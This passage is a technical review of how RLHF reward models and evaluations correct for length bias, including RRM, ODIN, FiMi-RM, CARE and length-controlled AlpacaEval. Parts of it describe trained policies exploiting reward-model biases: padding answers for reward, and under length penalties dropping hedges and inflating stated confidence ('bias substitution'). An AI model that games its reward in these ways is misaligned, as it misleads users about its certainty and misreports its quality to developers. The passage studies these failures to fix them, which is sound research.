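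Recent work on reward models still relies on pooled independence. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) prove that their method can recover the "bias-free" part of a text under certain assumptions. They define this part as the largest set of hidden variables that are independent of the unwanted attribute, and the text includes the prompt as well as the response. If the attribute is length, the bias-free part would usually exclude task type and requested detail, because both are correlated with length. A reward model trained on what remained might lack the information to distinguish a request for a lookup from a request for an analysis. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue that a reward model can rarely do without such information. The proof doesn't prevent this loss, because it shows only that the method recovers the variables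 that fit the definition, even if the definition excludes too much.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, state the same condition for CausalRM, a method that splits a reward model's internal representation into a part that predicts preferences and a part that should not. To test for length bias, they grouped the preferred answers to maths problems by length and averaged the rewards in each group. CausalRM's averages had a standard deviation of only 0.03, while other reward models gave lower scores to longer answers.

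That pattern is hard to interpret because each length group contains answers to different problems. If harder problems get longer solutions and lower scores, the other models' scores would fall with length even if they had no bias against it. CausalRM's scores could also look flat across the groups even if they change with length within each problem. Its accuracy on new preference data is more informative. On maths problems from outside its training distribution, it chose the preferred answer in 85.6% of comparisons, compared with 83.0% for a standard reward model. This improvement doesn't show that the model ignores length.

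### What true invariance would require

If a developer solved these problems and achieved exact counterfactual invariance, the reward model would have to give equal scores to the 100-word and 400-word answers in the earlier worked example, because they have the same content. It would predict that each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred on both kinds of prompt, although raters clearly prefer the short answer on one kind and the long answer on the other.

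Requiring the reward to be independent of length given the prompt removes the prompt as a confounder. But it also prevents the prompt from acting as an effect modifier, where length matters more on some prompts than on others, because it requires length to have no effect on the reward for any prompt.

A reward model that used the utilities from the worked example would fail all three conditions. If the two kinds of prompt were equally common, its average reward would be −0.625 for the 100-word answers and −1.125 for the 400-word answers. No prompt offset could close this gap of 0.5, because both lengths occur on both prompts and any offset would shift both averages equally.

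| Reward model | Counterfactual invariance | Marginal independence | Independence given the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length-biased, with two bins or the normal distribution | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Prompt-only | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Based on appropriate length | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The prompt-only model satisfies two of the three conditions but is useless for choosing between answers. Fawkes and Evans prove that, for almost all causal models with discrete variables, an invariant function can depend only on variables that the attribute doesn't affect, such as the prompt. If length affected every feature of an answer, an invariant reward could depend only on the prompt, so it couldn't rank two answers to the same prompt.

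To avoid this, a developer has to specify what stays fixed when length changes. If the content stays fixed, a reward that is invariant to length can still depend on the content. But if lengthening an answer also adds examples, invariance would stop the reward model from giving credit for those examples.

### The robust reward model

In *RRM* (short for "robust reward model"), Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) try to remove unwanted preferences without measuring length or any other attribute. Their causal graph has two routes from a pair of answers to the label. One passes through a contextual signal, which reflects how well each answer meets what the prompt needs. The other passes through a context-free artefact, which depends only on the answers. Their examples include length, bold text, bullet points and stock phrases. They want a reward model in which the artefact has no effect on the label.

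Ordinary preference data can't always show whether style itself affects the label. Suppose the answer that serves the prompt better is always longer, in proportion to how much better it serves the prompt. The label could then be due to the answer's length or to how well it serves the prompt, and the data can't separate the two because of this extreme lack of overlap.

Length is context-free in the sense that a program can count words without reading the prompt. But length may still be related to the prompt, and the value of an extra hundred words may vary between prompts. The graph allows for both. Its contextual signal depends on the prompt and both answers, so it could include how well an answer's length suits the prompt. The training data must make it possible to distinguish this legitimate use of length from a general preference for longer answers.

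Liu and colleagues do this by swapping answers between prompts. For each prompt, they take the chosen and rejected answers from two other prompts and create 14 new comparisons:

- In eight, one of the prompt's own answers beats an answer to another prompt. This applies even to the answer that raters originally rejected.
- In six, two answers to other prompts are compared, and the label is a tie.

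Most of these comparisons are easy, so the researchers sampled half of them and kept only those on which an ordinary reward model was off by at least 20 percentage points. Adding these to the original comparisons increased the data from about 700,000 examples to 2.4 million.

The swaps remove most of the overall association between length and winning. In the original data, about 60% of chosen answers were longer than the rejected ones. In the unfiltered swaps, each answer wins exactly as often as it loses, so the longer answer should win about half of them. With one original comparison for every eight decided swaps, the longer answer would win (0.6 + 8 × 0.5)/9, or about 51%, of all decided comparisons.

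If we swapped answers between the lookup and analysis prompts in the earlier table, the lookup answers of 50 and 150 words would beat the analysis answers of 300 and 400 words on the lookup prompt and lose to them on the analysis prompt. A reward model could therefore learn from the swaps that lookups call for shorter answers than analyses do. But it would learn the lengths that models usually write, which may be far from appropriate.

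The swaps also do not force a reward model to drop a preference for length, although Liu and colleagues state that training on the augmented data removes the artefact's effect on the label. Suppose a reward model gives 0 to every irrelevant answer, and 5 plus a small bonus for length to every relevant one. It would rank a prompt's own answers above all others and treat two irrelevant answers as tied, as the swaps require. It would still favour the longer of two relevant answers, which is consistent with the original labels.

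Liu and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model and an RRM from Gemma-2-9b-it, an open-weight language model. They tested both on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model prefers the better answer. They also used each reward model to train a policy, and compared each policy's answers with GPT-4's on AlpacaEval 2.

| | Ordinary reward model | RRM |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench average | 80.6% | 84.2% |
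| Chat | 97.8% | 96.5% |
| Difficult chat | 51.5% | 65.6% |
| Safety | 78.5% | 83.9% |
| Reasoning | 94.6% | 90.6% |
| Policy's win rate | 41.1% | 43.3% |
| Policy's win rate, adjusted for length | 33.5% | 52.5% |
| Policy's average answer | 2,416 characters | 1,723 characters |

The policy trained with the RRM wrote answers 29% shorter than those of the policy trained with the ordinary reward model, and still had a slightly higher unadjusted win rate. Much of the extra length therefore had no benefit on this test.

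Whether the RRM succeeded by ignoring style is less clear. When Liu and colleagues left out the tied comparisons, the results hardly changed, with an adjusted win rate of 51.7% and an average length of 1,722 characters. In all the remaining swaps, the preferred answer was the relevant one, which a reward model can identify only by reading the prompt. Cai and colleagues found that ordinary reward models usually chose the same answer even when the prompt was replaced with an unrelated one. The RRM may therefore have improved mainly because it made more use of the prompt.

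Accuracy on reasoning fell by four percentage points. Liu and colleagues suggest that artefacts have less influence on maths and coding, so there was less to gain from removing them. The swaps may also have done some harm, since they label an incorrect solution to the right problem as better than a correct solution to a different one. Liu and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with safety, since a swap can make an unsafe answer the winner even though safety should sometimes count regardless of the prompt.

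They also tested artefacts they had added themselves. They put "Sure, here is the response:" before 10% of the chosen answers in the training data, then had each reward model pick the best of 8 or 64 answers, some of which began with the phrase. The RRM picked those answers less often. The phrase really was independent of the prompt here, because they had added it at random. The result is good evidence about stock phrases, but length in real data depends on what the user asked.

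Lu and colleagues build this independence into their method. They train a decoder, a small model that tries to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from an answer. The reward model's training then takes into account how well the decoder can reconstruct the prompt from each answer. Each prompt in the decoder's training data has four answers, so features that vary between them, such as verbosity, average out, while the user's intention is common to all four. With this addition, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.2% to 86.8%.

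But length averages out only if it varies independently of the prompt. If all four answers to a request for a detailed guide are long, the decoder can use their length to infer the request. The method would then treat the typical length for a prompt as part of the user's intention, and only departures from that length as artefacts. This may be better than ignoring length altogether, but it doesn't match the assumption of independence.

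### When a global rule is reasonable

One practical advantage of ignoring length on every prompt is that a developer doesn't have to classify prompts by task type or requested detail, which is difficult even for people. In Search Arena, human annotators reached only moderate agreement on a prompt's main intent.

A global rule is also harder to exploit. Suppose length had no true effect on preference for any of 20 kinds of prompt, but a developer estimated the effect separately for each. About half of the estimates would be positive by chance, and reinforcement learning would lengthen the answers to those prompts. A reward model that ignored length would not create this incentive. A reward that peaks at an appropriate length limits padding, because answers longer than the peak score lower, but the developer has to estimate the peak well.

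The rule would be correct if raters' preference for longer answers were purely an error. Suppose raters add 0.41 to the log-odds of the longer answer on every prompt, but would reject this preference on reflection. Subtracting 0.41 would then recover their considered judgement, and estimating a separate correction for each kind of prompt would only add noise. Even then, it would be wrong to enforce marginal independence, because the prompt offsets could still be correlated with length.

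Preference labels alone can't establish that a preference is an error. Ng and colleagues propose identifying spurious preferences by comparing raters, assuming that all raters share the preferences that matter but not the spurious ones. They acknowledge that this method can't distinguish a spurious factor that influences every rater from a genuine reason to prefer a response. A preference for longer responses could well be a spurious factor that all raters share.

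The argument that raters' length preferences are errors does not hold when the prompt asks for a specific length. If a user asks for two sentences, a rater who prefers a two-sentence answer to a longer one with the same content is not making a mistake. A preference for longer answers can therefore be purely an error only when the prompt leaves the length open and longer answers serve the user no better.

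Invariance is easier to defend for narrower attributes, such as stock opening phrases or sentences that repeat the previous one, because these rarely help anyone on any prompt. Total length includes such padding, but it also includes useful content, such as the steps of a guide. A developer could require a reward model to ignore stock phrases on every prompt and still let the effect of total length depend on what the user asked for.

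## Reward models that correct for length with and without the prompt

Most published corrections for length bias make the same adjustment on every prompt. A few newer ones vary how much length counts depending on the prompt.

### The same correction for every prompt

The simplest correction is to balance the training data. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that sorts comparisons into 10-token bins by length gap and makes the longer answer win as often as it loses in each bin.

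Suppose the longer answer won 80 of 100 comparisons on analysis prompts and 40 of 100 on lookups, all with the same length gap. A developer could balance the data by randomly discarding a third of the 120 comparisons that the longer answer won. Its win rate would then fall from 80% to 73% on analysis prompts and from 40% to 31% on lookups. In log-odds, both fall by log(1.5), or 0.41. This balancing therefore lowers the longer answer's log-odds by the same amount on every prompt, which is right only if raters overvalue length equally on all of them. If they overvalue it only on analysis prompts, a reward model trained on the balanced data will score short answers to lookups too highly.

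ODIN, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, changes the reward model instead. It has two output layers, or heads, that each score the answer. Training pushes the length head's scores to correlate with length and the quality head's scores not to. Developers then use only the quality head for reinforcement learning. Because training computes the correlation across answers to different prompts, ODIN can penalise score differences between prompts, a weakness it shares with the pooled penalty in Wang and colleagues' causal reward model.

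FiMi-RM, the method in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, drops ODIN's assumption that reward rises with length in a straight line. Its developers first train an ordinary reward model, length bias included. They then train a small network to predict the reward from the answer's length alone, without the prompt or the text. Finally, they continue training the reward model with the loss

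preference loss + |correlation between the reward and the network's prediction|,

and switch between the two models every eight steps so that the fitted curve keeps up with the changing rewards.

The fitted curve rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and sometimes dipped. Part of this shape may come from the prompts. If answers over 100 tokens mostly respond to different questions than shorter answers do, the curve also reflects differences between the questions.

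When Qwen2.5-7B wrote eight answers to each prompt and a reward model picked one, the answers picked by FiMi-RM had a length-controlled win rate of 72.6%, compared with 68.3% for an ordinary reward model and 71.4% for ODIN. All were compared against the same reference answers, written by the supervised model that all the methods started from. However, the paper expresses doubt about its own target, questioning "whether the Pearson correlation coefficient is truly zero" for human preferences, since people often rate a thorough explanation above a brief, vague one.

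Kim and colleagues use counterfactual rewriting to generate some pairs of answers with similar content but different lengths, and others with similar lengths but different content, then train a reward model on both. They report less length bias and more concise answers from the trained policy. Holding content fixed addresses the main way the prompt confounds length and approval. But the method still treats length as irrelevant when the content is the same, even for a user who needs a short answer.

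| Method | What it changes | What it assumes about the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Data balancing | Which comparisons the model trains on | Raters overvalue length equally on every prompt |
| ODIN | The correlation between score and length | Scores pooled over prompts should not correlate with length |
| FiMi-RM | The correlation between score and a fitted length curve | One curve describes the bias on every prompt |
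| Counterfactual rewriting | The answers the model compares | Length has no value of its own on any prompt |

### A length weight that depends on the prompt

Bu and colleagues propose *adaptive length bias mitigation*, which keeps ODIN's two heads and adds a third. The third head reads only the prompt and produces a weight for the length score:

reward = quality score + (weight for this prompt) × (length score).

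Suppose a long answer has a quality score of 1 and a length score of 2, and a short answer has a quality score of 1.5 and a length score of 0. If the prompt's weight on length is 0.5, the rewards are 2 and 1.5, and the long answer has a 62% chance of winning. If the weight is 0, the rewards are 1 and 1.5, and its chance is 38%. ODIN in effect sets the weight to 0 on every prompt.

The main training loss is the usual Bradley–Terry loss on the combined reward. Three further terms separate the quality head from the length head. The first trains each head to predict the label on its own. The second rewards a high correlation between the length score and the token count, and penalises any correlation between the quality score and the token count. The third pushes the two heads to use different directions in the model's internal representation.

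The weight plays the same role as b(x) in the earlier equation, which is the effect of length for a given prompt. But it can only make the reward favour longer or shorter answers to that prompt. If the length score rises steadily with length, the length part of the reward does not peak at an appropriate length, so a policy could still increase its reward by padding its answers to any prompt with a positive weight. The quality head also has the same problem as ODIN's, because its correlation with length is again calculated across different prompts.

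Bu and colleagues trained four reward models from Vicuna-7B, an open-weight language model, on WebGPT's 19,600 comparisons. They call a comparison "length-sensitive" if raters preferred the longer answer and "length-neutral" if they preferred the shorter one.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Correlation of reward with length | Failures, length-sensitive | Failures, length-neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
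| Plain | 0.622 | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.64 |
| Balanced data | 0.591 | −0.11 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| ODIN | 0.579 | −0.07 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Adaptive | 0.632 | −0.02 | 0.30 | 0.47 |

The adaptive model was the most accurate, and its rewards had almost no overall correlation with length. It was also more accurate than the two uniform corrections with two other base models and on two other data sets. But the plain model was more accurate than the adaptive model with both of those base models, Llama-3-8B (0.645 against 0.633) and Vicuna-13B (0.633 against 0.629), and on technical questions from Stack Exchange (0.607 against 0.591). The adaptive model was more accurate than the plain model on the other data set, which contained multi-turn dialogues (0.651 against 0.634).

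To test whether the prompt head adapts to the prompt, Bu and colleagues took questions from four forums (academia, cooking, baking and legal advice). They lengthened the preferred answer and shortened the rejected one, then did the reverse, and measured how much the reward model's accuracy changed between the two versions. A large change means the model relies heavily on length. The plain model relied heavily on length in every forum, while ODIN relied on it much less. The adaptive model's reliance varied roughly with the correlation between length and human ratings in each forum.

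This is the most direct evidence that the method works as its developers intend, because the forum is a property of the question, not the label. The evidence is still limited, because the trend covers only four forums and the measure ignores sign, so it can't distinguish a model that favours short answers from one that favours long ones. The human correlations may also reflect better content in longer answers.

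The last test used each reward model to train a policy. GPT-4o compared each policy's answers with those of the policy trained on the plain reward model.

| Policy | Average tokens | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 198 | 16% | 34% | 50% |
| Balanced data | 125 | 25% | 30% | 45% |
| ODIN | 206 | 28% | 41% | 31% |
| Adaptive | 228 | 37% | 35% | 28% |

The plain policy averaged 261 tokens, so the adaptive one did slightly better with shorter answers. On length-neutral prompts, ODIN and the adaptive model each beat the plain policy 8 percentage points more often than they lost to it. The difference between them came from length-sensitive prompts, where the adaptive model led the plain policy by 10 points and ODIN trailed it by 14. All the percentages in each group are multiples of two, which would fit 50 prompts per group. If there were only 100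 prompts in all, a lead of 37 wins to 28 could easily be chance.

### What the two groups measure

Bu and colleagues classify each comparison as length-sensitive or length-neutral by which answer won, so a prompt with two comparisons can be length-sensitive in one and length-neutral in the other. The group names suggest two kinds of prompt, and the paper introduces them that way, with a request to "explain like I'm five" as a length-sensitive example and a question about what makes garlic spicy as a length-neutral one.

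This makes the failure rates hard to interpret. A model that always chose the longer answer would never fail on length-sensitive data, and the FiMi-RM paper points out that it could do this without understanding any of the text. Any model that relies less on length will lose some of that accuracy, whatever the prompts required.

A rough calculation shows how much of the apparent damage comes from the definition. Suppose a reward model's log-odds of choosing the preferred answer are a + b when that answer is longer and a − b when it is shorter. Then b measures a general lean towards longer answers, and a measures everything else the model uses, including any knowledge of when length is useful. The failure rates on WebGPT give these values:

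| Reward model | Judgement apart from the lean (a) | Lean towards longer answers (b) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| Balanced data | 0.38 | −0.15 |
| ODIN | 0.32 | −0.12 |
| Adaptive | 0.48 | 0.34 |

If the plain model kept its a of 0.42 but lost its lean, it would be right 60% of the time in both groups. Its failure rate on length-sensitive data would double from 19% to 40%, even though it judged content as well as before. Losing the lean therefore accounts for about four fifths of the increase in failures under balancing and ODIN. The rest may be real harm, since a is lower for both. The adaptive model has the highest a, which is expected if it has learned when length matters, but the differences are small and Bu and colleagues give no margins of error.

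The same calculation supports the FiMi-RM paper's claim that the method removed a shortcut and not the model's ability to judge. With Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy fell from 80.7% to 73.6% where the preferred answer was longer, and rose from 56.9% to 65.7% where it was shorter. The lean *b* dropped from 0.58 to 0.19, while *a* barely changed, from 0.85 to 0.84.

A fairer test would sort prompts by what they ask for before looking at the labels, as Search Arena's intent categories do. Nobody seems to have tested the adaptive model this way beyond the four forums.

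### Overcorrection and bias substitution

Overcorrection does occur, and tests that hold correctness fixed provide better evidence of it. Using one such test, on school maths, Fein and colleagues found that several recent reward models penalised padding too heavily. Yet for one of these models, Skywork-Llama-8B, reward and length had a positive rank correlation of 0.27 across the varied prompts of RewardBench 2. A developer who relied on that correlation would have increased the length penalty and made the error on maths worse.

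Fein and colleagues correct each reward model separately. They find the direction in its internal representation that separates padded from concise correct answers, and remove that component from the representation of every answer. For an older model that favoured padding, this lowered the correlation between reward and length on RewardBench 2 from 0.61 to 0.07. For Skywork-Llama-8B, it raised the correlation slightly, to 0.31, because that model had penalised padding. Once built, the correction uses no information about the prompt, but it does depend on the prompts used to build it. For open-ended AlpacaEval prompts, they built a new direction from AlpacaEval answers instead of reusing the one from school maths.

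A pooled correction can appear to work and still fail among answers to the same prompt. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) re-tested a published method that fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts it. On AlpacaEval, the average size of the pooled correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037 across five reward models. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the four newer models now favoured shorter answers, and three of them had a stronger correlation with length than before the correction. On school maths, all five now favoured longer answers, and the correlation grew in the four newer ones. The accuracy of the maths answers that one model selected fell by 3.6 percentage points. These results show that the failure in the previous section's invented examples of marginal independence also occurs in working reward models.

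Lamparth and colleagues also describe *bias substitution*, in which removing one bias leads the policy to exploit another. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward per 100 tokens on every prompt. They trained four times at each setting.

| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
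| Accuracy on open-ended trivia | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. The model also became worse at giving higher confidence to its correct answers than to its wrong ones. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty caused the change. Lamparth and colleagues' explanation is that reward models already tend to score down hedges such as "I'm not certain", and a length penalty discourages them further because they add words. The lower trivia accuracy may also come from shorter answers leaving the model less room to work out a fact before stating it.

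They prove that no score on a fixed test set can distinguish a successful correction from substitution or overcorrection. They construct four starting policies that share the same reward model, correction and test data, so every test score is identical, yet training leads to a different outcome for each policy. To tell these outcomes apart, a developer has to train or select answers with the corrected reward, and measure confidence and flattery as well as length. None of the 30 corrections they surveyed was published with enough of this information.

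*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) corrects several biases in a reward model at once and chooses which ones to correct for each data set. It first learns a separate adjustment to the model's final layer for each of several attributes, including length, formatting, confidence and flattery. Given a new data set, it ranks the attributes by how strongly the rewards vary with them and by how much each adjustment would change the rewards, then applies the highest-ranked adjustments. It needs the answers and their rewards, but no preference labels.

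Choosing the adjustment separately for each data set worked better than using a fixed one on two of three benchmarks. When BiasReducer could make only one adjustment, its average gains in accuracy were 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 percentage points. The single adjustment that had worked best on the original training data gave gains of 6.6, 10.1 and 1.0 points. When BiasReducer could make several adjustments, its gains rose to 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points.

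The largest gain is on the Arena-StyleConflict benchmark, and it needs the same caution as the failure rates on WebGPT. The unedited reward models chose correctly only 33% of the time, which suggests that the benchmark consists mainly of comparisons where judging by style gives the wrong answer. Relying less on style would raise accuracy on such a set almost automatically, and the edited models still reached only 51%, about what guessing would achieve.

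The results after training are more persuasive. With the original reward model, Qwen3-4B's answers grew from 274 to 331 words, and Claude Sonnet 5 rated their quality at 4.29 out of 10. With the edited one, they averaged 285 words and scored 4.53. Llama-3.2-3B's answers were of the same quality with either reward model, but shorter with the edited one.

BiasReducer adapts to the data set rather than to each prompt, so coding and creative writing prompts in the same data set get the same adjustments. In the French arena, responses with code blocks won more often on coding prompts and less often on writing prompts, so a single adjustment for code blocks would not suit both.

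### Rewarding answers that reflect the prompt

Causal decomposition, the method of Lu and colleagues introduced earlier, brings the prompt in without measuring length at all. It uses the decoder's error, e, in reconstructing the prompt from an answer, which is low if the answer contains clear signs of what the user asked. The reward model then trains on the loss

−log σ([r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)] + k · [e(chosen) − e(rejected)]),

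where k sets the strength of the correction. If the chosen answer has the lower error, the second bracket is negative, so the loss is higher and the reward model has to separate the two answers further. In the ideal case, the result is the ordinary reward minus k times the error. An answer that could have been written for any prompt therefore loses reward.

To test the decoder, Lu and colleagues had a language model rewrite preferred answers to be longer or more flattering. The original had the lower error 88% of the time. But when the decoder compared answers that raters had preferred with ones they had rejected, the preferred answer had the lower error only 49% of the time, no better than chance. Lu and colleagues regard this as a strength because it means the error adds information that the labels lack, but it also means the error alone can't be used to tell which answer is better.

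Their 9-billion-parameter reward model improved most on difficult chat (from 63.4% to 68.9%) and reasoning (from 82.9% to 89.9%). Its overall score was 86.8%, compared with 85.9% for their version of RRM, but RRM scored higher with the 2-billion-parameter model, at 75.5% to 74.5%. When the larger model selected the best of eight answers, its length-controlled win rate rose only from 48.3% to 49.9%.

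Lu and colleagues also tested their reward model and an ordinary one on lengthened and shortened versions of the same answer. The ordinary model favoured one version about three times as often as the other, while theirs chose each almost equally often. Their model also preferred an on-topic answer to a longer one that strayed from the topic 64% of the time, compared with 50% for the ordinary model.

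The even split shows that the model became neutral about length on average, but not that it prefers the longer version when a prompt needs it and the shorter one when it doesn't. Reconstructing the prompt mainly tests whether an answer is on topic, and a padded answer can still be on topic. The response-conditioned model described earlier learns something closer to appropriate length, because its training prompts state the desired length.

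Staying close to the prompt can also be the wrong aim. If someone asks for something dangerous, a refusal may look off topic and a harmful answer may match the request well. Accuracy on safety fell from 89.7% to 88.2%, even though Lu and colleagues switched the correction off for the most extreme cases. They also warn that an incorrect answer can have a low error if it is on topic.

### Length terms for each question in reasoning tasks

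A more precise approach is possible in maths and programming, where a program can check the final answer and correctness replaces the human label. Developers can sample many answers to the same question and see whether the longer ones are right more often. These studies mostly measure the length of the model's working, not of the text a user reads.

Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, compare several such penalties. One, called RLOO-LP, gives an incorrect answer nothing and a correct answer

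1 − α · σ((length − average for the question) / (standard deviation for the question)),

where the average and standard deviation come from correct answers to the same question. A 3,000-token solution gets a large deduction if most correct solutions take 1,000 tokens and a small one if they take 5,000. The constant α sets the size of the deduction.

Another, the adaptive length penalty (ALP), depends on how often the model solves the question:

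reward = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) − β · length · (share of sampled answers that are correct).

The share can't fall below one over the number of samples. With 16 samples, the penalty per token is 16 times as large on a question the model always solves as on one it solves once. The reasoning is that a hard question needs more working, so the model should be free to write more.

That difference can disappear if the training algorithm standardises rewards within each question, as GRPO does. If all 16 answers are correct, their rewards differ only because their lengths do, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the length penalty. The same happens if all 16 are wrong. The shortest wrong answer is then reinforced as strongly as the shortest correct answer would be on a question where all 16 were correct, unless the developer leaves such questions out of the update.

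In *To Think or Not to Think*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) question whether harder problems always benefit from longer reasoning. They sampled 64 answers to each question from three sizes of Qwen3 and grouped the questions by how often the model was right. Length made little difference on questions the model solved at most 25% of the time or more than 75% of the time. On the questions in between, accuracy was highest near the average length of a correct answer and fell for shorter or longer answers. Part of this pattern is unavoidable, because accuracy has little room to vary on questions that a model nearly always gets right or wrong. But the results still suggest that extra tokens are mostly wasted on the hardest questions, where ALP penalises them least.

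Their own method, CARE, makes no assumption about difficulty. For each question, it sorts 16 sampled answers by length and compares the accuracy of the shorter eight with that of the longer eight. The reward is then

(1 if correct, otherwise 0) + d · length / maximum length,

where d is −1 if the shorter half was more accurate, +1 if the longer half was, and 0 if they tied. Suppose six of the shorter eight are right and three of the longer eight. With a maximum of 6,144 tokens, a correct answer of 2,000 tokens earns 0.67 and a correct one of 4,000 earns 0.35. Since the length term never exceeds 1, a correct answer can't score below an incorrect one to the same question.

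CARE thus treats the question as a confounder, by comparing answers only within one question, and as an effect modifier, by letting the direction of the length effect differ between questions. This makes the length term noisy. If each answer had a 50% chance of being right regardless of length, the two halves would tie only about 20% of the time, so CARE would favour longer or shorter answers by chance in the other 80%. These errors should partly cancel over many training steps, because they have no consistent direction. When He and colleagues tried scaling the length term by the difference in accuracy, which would reduce the noise, average accuracy was lower.

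The table gives average accuracy and tokens over four sets of maths problems.

| Training method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 41.2%, 9,049 tokens | 54.8%, 7,767 tokens | 58.6%, 8,371 tokens |
| ALP | 42.3%, 9,862 tokens | 54.9%, 7,389 tokens | 58.8%, 8,292 tokens |
| CARE | 43.8%, 8,154 tokens | 57.4%, 6,907 tokens | 59.6%, 7,707 tokens |

CARE had the best average accuracy and used the fewest tokens at every size. In a separate experiment, He and colleagues applied the same length penalty or reward to every question, and both did badly. With the penalty, Qwen3-4B's answers first became shorter and then grew again, mainly because its incorrect answers got longer. With the reward, later increases in length came with more repetition.

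Even for one question and one model, the most useful length depends on how someone will use the answers. Nohara and colleagues trained many policies with different penalties and found that accuracy usually peaked at a moderate average length. On one olympiad-level set, Qwen3-4B-Base reached 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens and 19.5% with over 12,000. But the most common answer among many samples was right more often as length increased, even where the accuracy of single answers had levelled off or fallen. With longer working, more of the individual answers differed from the most common one. A user who takes a majority vote may therefore want longer working than one who reads a single answer.

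Applying CARE to ordinary chat would mean replacing the correctness check with a reward model or a human rating. If the replacement overvalued length, the longer half would tend to win even on prompts where the extra words were padding, and CARE would then reward the padding. CARE can find the useful length for a maths question because a program checks only the final number, regardless of how long the working is.

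## Length-controlled evaluation and the prompt

The same problem arises when researchers rank finished models. AlpacaEval, the automatic test used in several of the earlier studies, has a fixed set of 805 instructions. The tested model and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, answer each one, and a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities. Because the judge tends to favour longer answers, developers could raise a model's win rate just by telling it to write more.

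### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, set out to estimate what the win rate would be if the tested model's answers were as long as the baseline's. They first fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. For an instruction x, a tested model m and the baseline b,

log-odds that m wins = (θ_m − θ_b) + φ_m · tanh(length gap / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x.

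- The *model* term, θ_m − θ_b, is the difference in overall strength.
- In the *length* term, s is the standard deviation of the length gap and φ_m is the length coefficient. The function tanh flattens out at −1 and 1, so extra length has diminishing returns: a gap of one standard deviation counts as 0.76 and a gap of two as 0.96.
- In the *instruction* term, γ_x is the instruction's difficulty for the baseline, and ψ_m − ψ_b is how strongly this affects the tested model's chances.

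"Length-Controlled AlpacaEval" estimates each instruction's difficulty from all the models on the leaderboard together. It then fits the other coefficients separately for each model, so that adding a model doesn't change the scores already published.

The second step is to set the length gap to zero. Since tanh(0) = 0, the length term disappears, which leaves

length-controlled win rate = 100 × average over x of σ(θ_m − θ_b + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x).

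Suppose the model term is −0.5, the length coefficient is 1 and the instruction term is zero. If the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, its log-odds of winning are −0.5 + 0.76 = 0.26, or a 56% chance. Without the length term, its chance is 38%.

### What the difficulty term is for

In a ranking, the cause under study is the choice of model. Length is a mediator, because the model determines how long an answer is and the length then affects the verdict. Setting the length gap to zero is meant to remove the effect that passes through length and leave the rest of the model's effect.

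The prompt would confound a comparison of two models if they answered different mixes of prompts, such as mostly lookups for one and mostly analyses for the other. On AlpacaEval, every model answers the same 805 instructions, so the prompt mix can't explain a difference between models. Dubois and colleagues still include instruction difficulty in their regression because it accounts for some of the variation in the verdicts, which makes the other estimates less noisy.

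The difficulty term may also improve the estimate of the length coefficient, φ. Each model gives only one answer per instruction, so the regression has to estimate φ by comparing different instructions. It could therefore attribute to length an advantage that a model has only on hard instructions, as in the earlier example of a stronger and a weaker model. The term (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x helps prevent this by letting a model's strength vary with difficulty. But all models share one difficulty score per instruction, so the term can't capture, for example, that one model is unusually good at coding and also writes more on coding instructions.

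### One length coefficient for every instruction

The length coefficient φ_m differs between models but not between instructions. So although the method adjusts for the prompt, it assumes that the effect of length for a given model is the same on every prompt.

Suppose, as in an earlier example, that 100 extra words raise the log-odds of winning by 1 on how-to prompts and lower them by 1 on yes-or-no questions, and that the two kinds of prompt are equally common and equally difficult. A model whose content is as good as the baseline's writes 100 more words on how-to prompts and 100 fewer on yes-or-no questions. Its log-odds of winning are 1 on both, so it wins 73% of the time. Because the win rate is the same whether the model's answers are longer or shorter, the regression estimates φ at zero and attributes the whole advantage to the model term. The length-controlled win rate is therefore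 also 73%, although the model would win 50% of the time if the two answers to every prompt were equally long.

This error may be welcome, since many users would want a model to rank higher for choosing suitable lengths. But it means the corrected score can still include an effect of length. The opposite error is also possible, because a single coefficient will penalise longer answers to yes-or-no questions even if the judge overvalues length only on how-to prompts.

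### Results of the correction

To test the method, Dubois and colleagues told models either to be as concise as possible while giving all the necessary information, or to answer in as much detail as possible. The table shows how the win rates changed.

| Model | Concise, original | Concise, length-controlled | Detailed, original | Detailed, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9% | 41.9% | 64.3% | 51.6% |
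| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 18.2% | 24.4% | 30.3% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% | 21.6% | 23.2% | 33.8% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 23.0% | 24.6% | 23.2% |

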